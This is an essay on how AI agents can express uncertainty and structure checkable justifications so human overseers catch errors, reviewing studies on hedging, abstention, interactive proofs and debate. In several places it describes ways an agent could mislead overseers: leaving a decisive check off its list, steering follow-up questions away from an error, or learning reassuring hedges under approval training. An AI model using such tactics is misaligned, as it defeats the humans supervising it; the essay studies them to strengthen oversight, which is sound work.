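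Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and overseers can check 150 thoroughly. Checking 150 at random would find about 15 errors. If the agent flags 150 outputs as doubtful and 60 of those are wrong, checking the flagged ones finds four times as many errors for the same work.

The other 40 wrong outputs have no flag. An unflagged output is wrong 4.7% of the time, compared with 10% for all outputs, so it deserves somewhat more trust, but overseers may trust it far too much. Suppose they normally approve 60% of the wrong outputs they don't check. Random checks leave 85 errors, of which overseers approve 51. Checks guided by the flags leave 40, of which they approve 24, or all 40 if they now approve every unflagged output. If the flags caught only 30 errors, overseers who approved every unflagged output would approve 70 errors, more than with random checks. When overseers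 treat a missing flag as a guarantee, the flags have to catch about half of the errors to do as well as random checks.

### A model that is always 90% sure

The agent in the example is right 900 times in 1,000. If it attached "90% sure" to every output, it would be perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence would match how often it is right. But the overseers would have no reason to check one output before another, so they would be back to finding 15 errors.

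A model's stated confidence can also separate right outputs from wrong ones without being well calibrated. A model that gave 99% to every right output and 98% to every wrong one would be badly overconfident about its mistakes, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could find all of them. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the two properties separately in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, using expected calibration error for calibration (lower is better) and AUC for separation (0.5 is no better than guessing). An overseer needs separation to decide what to check first. She needs calibration to decide whether a check is worth half an hour, because that depends on whether "doubtful" means wrong one time in twenty or one time in two.

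### How well models' words and numbers match their accuracy

Tao and colleagues tested several models on three sets of factual questions. They trained a small program on human ratings to convert hedges such as "probably" into percentages so they could be scored. Each cell below gives the calibration error followed by the AUC for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Source of the confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
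|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.57 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.67 |
| Stated percentage | 0.29 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.26 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.71 | 0.11 / 0.81 |

On two of the three sets, the stated percentages were worse calibrated than the hedges but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A reader could use them to rank outputs but would be misled by taking them at face value. Agreement among repeated answers was the best calibrated on all three sets, but it requires the model to answer each question many times.

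*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) also found that stated numbers were poorly calibrated, the worst of four signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Hedges did better, and the probabilities that the models assigned internally to each option did best. Some of the information a model has about its likely errors therefore doesn't reach the reader.

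Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this loss in 16 models from 2024 and early 2025. They took a model's confidence in a claim to be the share of 20 further answers that supported it, and had another model rate how decisively the original answer stated the claim. Both run from 0 to 1:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in an answer

The researchers then averaged the scores so that each level of confidence counted equally. A model that states everything with full certainty scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, because they often sounded certain whatever their confidence. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best of several prompts for each set of questions. More elaborate prompts that asked the models to reflect on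 their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

Wording that matches a model's confidence may not match its accuracy. If a model makes the same mistake in all 20 answers, a faithful statement of its confidence will express high confidence in a wrong answer. Two methods designed to bring confidence closer to accuracy made the wording much less faithful, with scores of 0.10 to 0.29.

A model can word uncertainty poorly even when it only has to report someone else's numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods. Each forecast consisted of 100 probability estimates. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was. Likelihood and uncertainty differ because a 70% chance of success can be estimated from thousands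 of past cases or from ten. To get a perfect score of 1, a model had to use stronger phrases for higher values and use the whole range of phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model exceeded 0.40 for uncertainty. Giving the models the summary figures directly did not help.

The low uncertainty scores may exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the forecasts. The forecasts were also all fairly precise, with a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so calling them all "somewhat certain" was not unreasonable. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models. But its likelihood score suggests that a capable model can translate a probability into words consistently if it starts with a good one.

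Training may discourage models from stating uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reward models tend to favour certainty over accuracy, and that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right. Readers also take an unhedged statement as a confident one, so a model can sound overconfident without using words like "certainly".

### What people do with a hedge

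*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the second link by itself. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from an AI search engine that was right half the time, and everyone could look things up. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half opened with an impersonal one, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

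Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar questions with real uncertainty estimates from GPT-4o mini. One group saw a percentage for the whole answer, another saw a percentage for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw red shading on words the model had given a low probability. The values below for d′ (discrimination) and c (approval threshold) are calculated from the published figures.

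| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | | | |
| No hedges | 67% | 89% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48% | 89% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| First-person group, other answers | 56% | 92% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52% | 83% | 0.91 | −0.50 |
| Impersonal group, other answers | 67% | 95% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
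| **Villavicencio and colleagues** | | | | |
| No uncertainty shown | 52% | 83% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| Percentage for the whole answer | 55% | 77% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Percentage for each step | 52% | 82% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Shaded words | 57% | 89% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

Within each group that saw hedges, people accepted hedged answers less often, whether the answers were wrong or right. The impersonal hedge lowered acceptance by 15 percentage points for wrong answers and 12 for right ones, and the first-person hedge by 8 and 3. These breakdowns are exploratory, but they give a rough idea of what a hedge achieves when readers do no more than these participants did. In the example of 1,000 outputs, an impersonal hedge on the 150 flagged outputs would lead readers to accept 31 of the 60 wrong ones instead of 40, and 75 of the 90 right ones instead of 85. Thorough checks would have caught all 60 wrong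 ones. The flag is therefore mainly useful for showing readers which outputs to check, and readers who only become a little more sceptical lose most of that benefit.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has the stronger effect, but the difference in accuracy between first-person and impersonal hedges was not significant. Only the first-person group was significantly more accurate overall than people who saw no hedges (72.8% against 63.9%), while the impersonal group reached 67.9%. On the answers that contained a hedge, the impersonal wording had the larger effect. People in the first-person group also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had *no* hedge. One explanation is that "I'm not sure" made them warier of the whole system, which they also reported less desire to use. Some of the gain may also have come from checking, as people in this group searched the internet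 for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

The experiment offers little sign that a missing hedge makes errors more believable. Participants who saw hedges on some answers accepted unhedged wrong answers no more often than participants who never saw a hedge. This is only partly reassuring, because participants saw just eight answers and the hedges were random. Overseers who have found hedges reliable for months may well put more trust in answers without them.

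Showing uncertainty in finer detail did not make people more accurate in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, and neither did any other format. Shading the doubtful words in red made people agree with the AI significantly more often overall, 73% of the time compared with 67% without any uncertainty display. Perhaps an answer with a few red words looks mostly certain. A word's probability also partly reflects how many other words the model could have used, which is unrelated to whether the claim is true. Showing a percentage for each step left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People clicked on sources for 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the clear breakdown let people assess reliability without outside sources.

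These failures could come from either link. The researchers deliberately did not select the answers for good uncertainty estimates, and models like this one are often overconfident when they are wrong. Each format also used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the display.

Highlighting the support for an answer carries a similar risk. In *HoT* (2025), an experiment with 63 students, highlighted facts helped people verify answers faster but also tended to make them believe an answer was right.

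### Different readers, different meanings

Small changes in how an answer expresses uncertainty can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers opening with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers opening with "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Rates differed even among near-synonyms, from 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" to 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's".

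Readers also disagree about how much confidence an expression conveys. Terranova and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest confidence that an expression could convey. English speakers' ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average, and some readers' ranges for the same expression did not overlap. If an agent writes "this is likely safe", one engineer may therefore check further while another approves. A percentage removes this ambiguity, although people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical probabilities too.

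The effect of stated uncertainty also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual people read trivia questions and the opening words of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on confident wording 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but readers gave those hedges less weight and were more willing to rely on hedged answers than in English.

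To estimate the danger, the researchers multiplied these rates by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong (11% in English and 15% in Japanese), which gave about 7% and 12%. This assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong. Participants never saw the answers themselves, so the experiment can't measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately or show how much an implausible answer would have reduced reliance.

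How confident a phrase sounds may not predict whether people act on it. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to confident expressions than speakers of most other languages did. The study had only seven to ten readers per language, but the contrast is a good reason to test hedges by counting readers' decisions as well as asking readers what the hedges mean.

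### Withholding an answer

An agent that is very unsure could decline to recommend anything. In the example, abstaining on the 150 flagged outputs would withhold 60 wrong recommendations and 90 right ones from the overseers. The effect on the remaining 850 depends on how people respond to a system that sometimes abstains.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the AI advised selectively, and for two decisions saw only "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation. Among the roughly 30% who rated their financial skills highest, the rate was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% after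 abstention. Among the others, it was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% after abstention, a drop that chance could explain.

When their first answers were wrong, self-rated experts who received constant advice accepted it less as the task went on. Those who had experienced abstention showed no such decline, so abstention seems to have prevented it. They also reported less mental effort, which may be part of the reason.

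The advice was always right, so these results cover only right outputs, and nobody knows whether abstention would also make people accept more wrong ones. The AI also abstained at random, so people became more receptive without better grounds for it. Suppose self-rated experts accepted wrong advice at the same rates as right advice. With constant advice, they would accept 38 of the 100 wrong outputs. If the agent abstained on the 150 flagged outputs, they would accept 21 of the remaining 40 wrong outputs. If it abstained on 150 outputs at random, they would accept 45 of the remaining 85, more than if it had never abstained.

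### Disclaimers and reassuring hedges

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" can't help readers choose what to check, and neither can a model that is always 90% sure. The notice may still make readers more cautious. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. But readers may also stop noticing it, as clinicians do with frequent alerts, and experiments with eight questions are too short to show how quickly this happens. The discounting of Japanese hedges is consistent with the idea that common hedges lose their force, but politeness norms could explain it equally well.

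Hedges can also persuade. Marketing research by Oba and Berger, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that the most persuasive hedges were those that implied high likelihood, such as "probably", and those in the first person. A sentence like "I think this is probably safe" could make an agent seem careful while still arguing for approval. The more doubtful hedges that Kim and colleagues tested left ratings of the system's trustworthiness about the same, though a few participants suspected that the AI hedged to seem thoughtful or to avoid blame. The risk is greater if developers train a model on approvals, because it could learn to use hedges that reassure people and avoid those that prompt them to check.

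### What an uncertainty statement should name

For the "legacy region" column, a useful statement might be: "I am about 70% sure that this deletion is safe. The doubt is whether a scheduled job uses the column, because the query log covers only 30 days and some finance reports run quarterly. Searching the scheduled jobs for the column's name would settle it." It has four parts, and the evidence for them is uneven:

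- **Which claim is doubtful.** Tested, with mixed results. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, marking doubtful steps or words did not improve accuracy. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies of code completion and search that highlighted the uncertain parts of a model's output, and they consider the results promising, particularly when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. Naming the claim in a sentence may work better than marking it, but Villavicencio and colleagues did not try it.
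- **How doubtful it is.** Tested the most. Verbal hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers and, to a lesser extent, right ones. A percentage for the whole answer brought no detectable benefit.
- **Why it is doubtful.** Untested in these experiments, none of which varied the reason by itself, though researchers have studied explanations of uncertainty in fact-checking.
- **What would settle it.** Untested as part of an uncertainty statement. The closest evidence comes from Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people who relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources.

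The last part may matter most to an engineer with time for three searches. "About 70% sure" is a reason to use one of them on this request, and the final sentence shows her what to search for.

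## Making claims easy to check and asking for a judgment first

An overseer may know what would settle a doubt but not have time to look. For the "legacy region" column, the check is a half-hour search of the scheduled jobs, and the engineer has time for only three such searches. A justification can help by making its claims quicker to check, so that she can check more of them in the same time. An organisation can also have her judge a request before she reads the agent's case for it.

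### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong AI outputs because checking seems to cost more than it is worth. With an AI's answer in front of her, a person can do the task herself, check the answer or simply accept it, and she tends to choose whatever gives the best return for the effort. In simplified form, a check pays when:

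chance that the output is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of approving it > verification cost

Suppose that 5% of the agent's deletions are harmful, that searching the scheduled jobs would expose all of them, and that the engineer spends five hours repairing each one. The search would save her an average of 0.05 × 1 × 5 hours, or 15 minutes, so she has little reason to spend half an hour on it. If a bad deletion takes up forty hours across the whole company, the same search saves the company an average of two hours. Looking at the query log takes a minute, but a 30-day log can't reveal a job that last ran seven weeks ago, so that check has no value for this error.

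Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. On harder ones, where solving the maze took much more effort than checking the explanation, people accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations than without. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for a right one. The effort needed to check an explanation may account for why explanations failed to help in the earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as answering the question.

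A maze is easier to check than most tasks, because anyone can trace a route and see whether it runs into a wall. Fok (2023) argues in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only if they help people verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. On this view, a faithful account of how the agent chose the column would help the engineer only if it gave her something to check. Such accounts sometimes do, as the transcripts did in Epoch AI's test.

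Fok also distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. The engineer was wrong to approve the deletion judging by the outcome, but her strategy may have been sensible if checking every request would have taken more effort than preventing the errors was worth. Making requests easier to check would change that tradeoff, but telling her to be more careful would not.

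### From a paragraph to a list of checks

Suppose the agent makes a stronger case for the deletion than before: "The legacy region column is a leftover from an earlier version of the shop. No query has read it in the last 30 days and no scheduled job depends on it, so removing it is a safe way to shorten the nightly backup by eleven minutes." The paragraph reads well, but the claim that matters most is half a sentence in the middle, and it is false. A list could make the same case like this:

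| Claim | How to check it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No query has read the column in the last 30 days. | Open the attached search of the query log. | 1 minute |
| No scheduled job uses the column. | Run the attached search of all job code for the column's name. | 2 minutes |
| Deleting the column shortens the nightly backup by eleven minutes. | Compare the attached timings of two test backups. | 1 minute |

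The second check would find the tax report, and it is also faster. After reading all forty requests, the engineer has 100 minutes left, enough for three half-hour searches or fifty two-minute ones. She could therefore run the decisive check on every request.

The list has weaknesses. A search for the column's name would miss a job that copies the whole table without naming its columns. More seriously, the agent could leave out the second row, and every remaining check would pass. The company would do better to write the list of required checks itself before the agent makes its case, and have the agent fill in the evidence.

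### Evidence within reach

People can check a claim against its source only if they open the source. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made sources easy to open in *Show me the evidence*. They had 208 people from English-speaking countries judge true-or-false verdicts by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open AI model, on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and the model's certainty was above 50% for only half of the eight. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

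Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could click to reveal the two documents behind the verdict in the same window. The explanation varied by group. One group of 69 read why the evidence supported the verdict. A group of 70 read which parts of the evidence agreed or conflicted, and how this affected the AI's certainty. The remaining 69 saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage. The table also gives d′ and c, calculated from the published averages.

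| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| d′ | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| c | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But having an explanation reduced the share of people who opened both documents for every claim from 83% to a little over half. Only three of the 208 people never opened a document. People reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, although both links were weak.

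Warren and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI successfully, because every group had the evidence. People also used more than a third of the wrong verdicts even though the documents were one click away. The experiment shows more clearly that people partly substitute an explanation for reading the evidence. This did no detectable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and readers could compare the two. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic this way.

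The high rate of opening documents is also partly due to the study's set-up. In early trials, participants judged whether each claim was true, and some read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to focus participants on the AI's verdict. Two short documents, chosen in advance and described as reasonably reliable, are also much easier to work through than all of a company's job code.

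### Checks with a guaranteed error rate

If an overseer can check only part of a justification, it would help to know how much a few passed checks prove. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) approaches this problem using interactive proofs, an idea from computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can't reproduce the prover's work, but asks questions that have a known chance of exposing a false claim. In the paper's version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who may make mistakes.

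The claim stays fixed. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details needed for it, and the person carries it out. She rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check adds to a score, and she accepts the claim once the score reaches a preset level. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it. Clarifying questions use up rounds without adding to the score.

The calculation needs two bounds on what can go wrong in a round. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes a round with a probability of at most:

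q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q)

The score starts at 1, and every passed check multiplies it by 1 ÷ q̄. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 1 ÷ δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model writes. For a 5% limit, the score has to reach 20. A true claim also has to pass every round, so if the model always supplies what the person needs, the chance of accepting a true claim after n rounds is at least cⁿ.

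One of the paper's examples is a matrix product, the result of multiplying two large tables of numbers. A person can test it by applying both sides of the equation to a random list of zeros and ones, and each such test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. For comparison, suppose the engineer's company has 100 scheduled jobs and she inspects one at random in each round. If only the tax report uses the column, each inspection has a 1% chance of picking it. With a 5% limit on accepting a false claim, the formulas give:

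| Check | q | c | Passed checks needed | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, careful person | 0.50 | 0.99 | 5 | at most 3.3% | at least 95% |
| Matrix product, less careful person | 0.50 | 0.90 | 6 | at most 2.8% | at least 53% |
| One random job out of 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 332 | at most 5% | no useful guarantee |

Spot checks therefore work well for errors that show up almost everywhere, but badly for an error in a single place. Inspecting each of the 100 jobs once would take less than a third of the work of 332 random inspections, and a text search would cover them all in two minutes. Following up on suspicious answers doesn't improve the guarantee, because the model's answers can steer the follow-up questions away from the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing follow-up questions with random checks, but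 if only a fifth of the checks are random, the number of checks needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

#### When errors in different rounds are linked

The guarantee requires both bounds to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, which is a demanding condition, although mistakes in different rounds need not be independent. Suppose that nine people in ten carry out every matrix check correctly, while the tenth has misunderstood the instructions and passes everything. The false acceptance rate after six rounds is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁶, or about 11.4%, and more rounds can't bring it below 10% because of the tenth person. Setting c at 0.9, because people get 90% of the checks right on average, would wrongly put the rate below 2.8%.

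Measuring people's average success rate is therefore not enough, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The method would need a bound that holds for each reviewer and for answers that a model has worded to make checking harder. They have not tested the method on people. In their worked comparison, five small matrix checks meet both error targets and one full multiplication narrowly misses, but the full multiplication also succeeds if its assumed difficulty is halved.

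Their simulations with language models in both roles give a rough idea of what happens without prescribed checks. A weaker Claude model, the verifier, questioned a stronger one, the prover, about difficult science questions. When the prover was told to defend a wrong answer, the verifier accepted it in 6% of runs, or 9% when the prover was also told that its verifier was a smaller model. The same pair did far worse with ordinary answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. The verifier accepted 32% of the wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones, so a dialogue can look like scrutiny even when the verifier can't tell good replies from bad ones.

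### Deciding before seeing the advice

An organisation can try to make people think before they read the AI's answer, instead of making checks easier. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people nutrition questions and a simulated AI. In their "cognitive forcing" designs, people either decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, waited for it, or saw it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

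Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people followed the AI less both when it was right and when it was wrong, which suggests they became more reluctant to follow it in general, more than they got better at telling good advice from bad.

Bo, Wan and Anderson found a similar pattern with language models in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). They had 400 people answer logic questions from the law school admission test or estimate quantities in pictures, then see a model's advice and answer again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with its uncertain parts highlighted, and some without its final answer, which they had to work out from the reasoning. These measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at choosing when to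 rely on the advice. In some cases people grew more confident after choosing wrongly. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment doesn't show what effect that step had.

Asking people to judge first may not teach them much either. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of nutrition decisions in which people learned more from explanations without a recommendation than from no AI help. When the recommendation came after their own decision, they learned nothing measurable.

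#### What happens when time is short

Hurried people tend to stay with whichever answer came first. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, they stayed with the AI's suggestion. In another study that Mastrianni and colleagues cite, by Cao and colleagues, people answered first, and those with less time were less willing to give up their own answer for the AI's. Asking for a judgment first may therefore lead people to anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, showing the AI's recommendation first led to faster answers of similar accuracy.

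Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied both when participants could use a chatbot and whether they had 10 or 30 minutes to work. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. Participants had seven documents of mixed quality, and the chatbot, which ran GPT-4o, could answer questions about them. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments, references to documents and judgments of how reliable those documents were.

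| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes the order reversed, but the differences between individual groups were too small to rule out chance. People with 30 minutes who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, with about as many arguments. Zhi and colleagues found no case in which the chatbot misrepresented a document, so their results concern the quality of people's reasoning and don't show whether making a judgment first protects against wrong advice.

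### Information or recommendations in an emergency

Mastrianni and colleagues tested the question on medical staff who routinely make decisions under time pressure. Thirty-five surgeons, emergency doctors and other providers listened to 12 simulated reports on injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. The reports lasted 91 seconds on average, and providers had until 30 seconds after each report to answer. In three cases, they had no AI help. In three others, a display collected the findings and marked abnormal ones. In the last six, the same display added a recommendation on each treatment once the report was over. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

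The researchers analyzed 816 decisions after excluding one person who had technical problems. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which chance could explain (0.8 to 2.0). Neither display slowed people down. The two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so these results don't show that information helps only when recommendations are added.

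Some evidence also suggests that the recommendations did not cause the whole improvement. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the provider had answered and moved on before it appeared. Final answers given before that point were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the information display, although the two displays were identical until then. Part of this gap could arise because some providers corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation, which removed that answer from the early group. Providers were also about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right, which would be surprising if the recommendations had driven their decisions.

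The experiment also shows the effect of judging first, because the recommendations came last, when most providers had already made up their minds. Judging first protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using most of the good advice. Providers who had chosen correctly kept their answer in 29 of the 31 decisions (94%) where the recommendation was wrong, but those who had chosen wrongly switched to the right answer in only 15 of the 66 decisions (23%) where the recommendation was correct.

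In a study by Mastrianni and colleagues, one doctor valued a conflicting recommendation because it made the doctor stop and think, but twelve participants ignored the recommendations altogether. Several worried about the legal consequences of overruling the AI, which could make a recommendation hard to reject even for someone who has already made their own judgment.

### Who does the extra work

A design is more likely to keep working under time pressure if it reduces the overseer's work. For example, the agent prepares the search of the job code, so the engineer needs only two minutes to run it. Putting evidence beside the claim means she doesn't have to find it, but she still has to read it. At the five minutes per claim that Warren and colleagues allowed, forty requests could take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is more time than she has. Nobody has tested whether people would open as much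 evidence in 30 seconds.

Other designs mostly leave the checking to the overseer. A disclaimer gives the engineer a warning but no way to check the claim, and with a bare link she still has to find the relevant passage. If the advice omits its final answer, she has to work out the conclusion herself. Asking her to judge first can be even worse, because she has no view about the column until she has investigated it. With only two minutes, she would have to guess from the column's name, and that guess might then anchor her later judgment.

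Asking for a judgment first suits overseers who form a view anyway, such as doctors listening to a report, and decisions important enough to justify the time. If the company wants the engineer to judge first, it could limit the rule to deletions that are hard to reverse and give her the job search before the agent's recommendation.

### What checkable formats can miss

A genuine quotation can mislead when its context is removed. One claim in the experiment by Warren and colleagues was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as was used to build it. The claim came from a real text, but the person who spread it had cut the quotation short. The full passage said that this could be true of a badly placed windmill, but that one on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A program that compares quoted words with the source would catch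 an invented quotation but not this one. Showing the sentences around a quotation would expose some of these cases, but it would not reveal a document that the agent never mentions. Participants were fairly alert to evidence used out of context, but the researchers warn that it may be harder to spot in longer or more complex documents.

Links can also persuade people who never open them. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and Liao, listing sources reduced overreliance, even though people clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from their contents. Kim and colleagues had vetted their sources for accuracy, but an AI could gain the same credibility by attaching a respectable link to a false claim. Some participants in the fact-checking study also found documents more credible because they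 contained statistics, although they didn't know who had produced the figures. A fairer test of links would attach some to claims that the linked pages don't support and count how many people approve those claims.

Some outputs don't divide into parts that a person can check. Zhang and colleagues exclude matters of taste, contested judgments and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Even when an argument does divide, checking its steps separately may not show whether it is valid. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. An argument can also fail as a whole even though each step seems sound, as the agent's original two sentences about the column did.

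The engineer faces a version of this problem because no search can prove that nobody will ever need the column. She can, however, make a mistake easier to fix. If she hides the column for a full quarter before deleting it, the tax report will fail while the data still exists, and someone can restore the column in minutes.

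## Justifications argued by two opposing AI systems

If the agent leaves the scheduled jobs off its list of checks, a second AI system rewarded for persuading the engineer to keep the column could point out the omission. The second system would have a reason to look for the tax report and show it to her, so the agent would gain less by claiming that no job uses the column. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

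An overseer with a single adviser has to find the flaw alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

### How consultancy and debate work

In a typical consultancy, the judge sees a question with two possible answers, one of them right. The researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. The consultant makes its case, the judge asks questions, and after a few rounds the judge picks an answer.

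In a debate, researchers assign one answer to each of two debaters, usually copies of the same model. In every round, each debater argues for its own answer and attacks what the other wrote in earlier rounds. The debaters often write at the same time, so neither gets the last word. Some versions let the judge ask questions.

In *open consultancy*, which Fabien Roger described in 2024, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to the engineer's situation, where the agent argues for a deletion it chose itself. Roger's version also trains the adviser to convince the judge, but later experiments have mostly left that step out.

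### The first experiments

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human advisers, many of them from New York University's debate team. The advisers had read a science fiction story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question but with AI advisers.

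| | Advisers | Judges | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 54% | 76% |

The exception, GPT-4 with human judges, probably arose because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Of the mistakes judges made with human consultants, 52% involved failing to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

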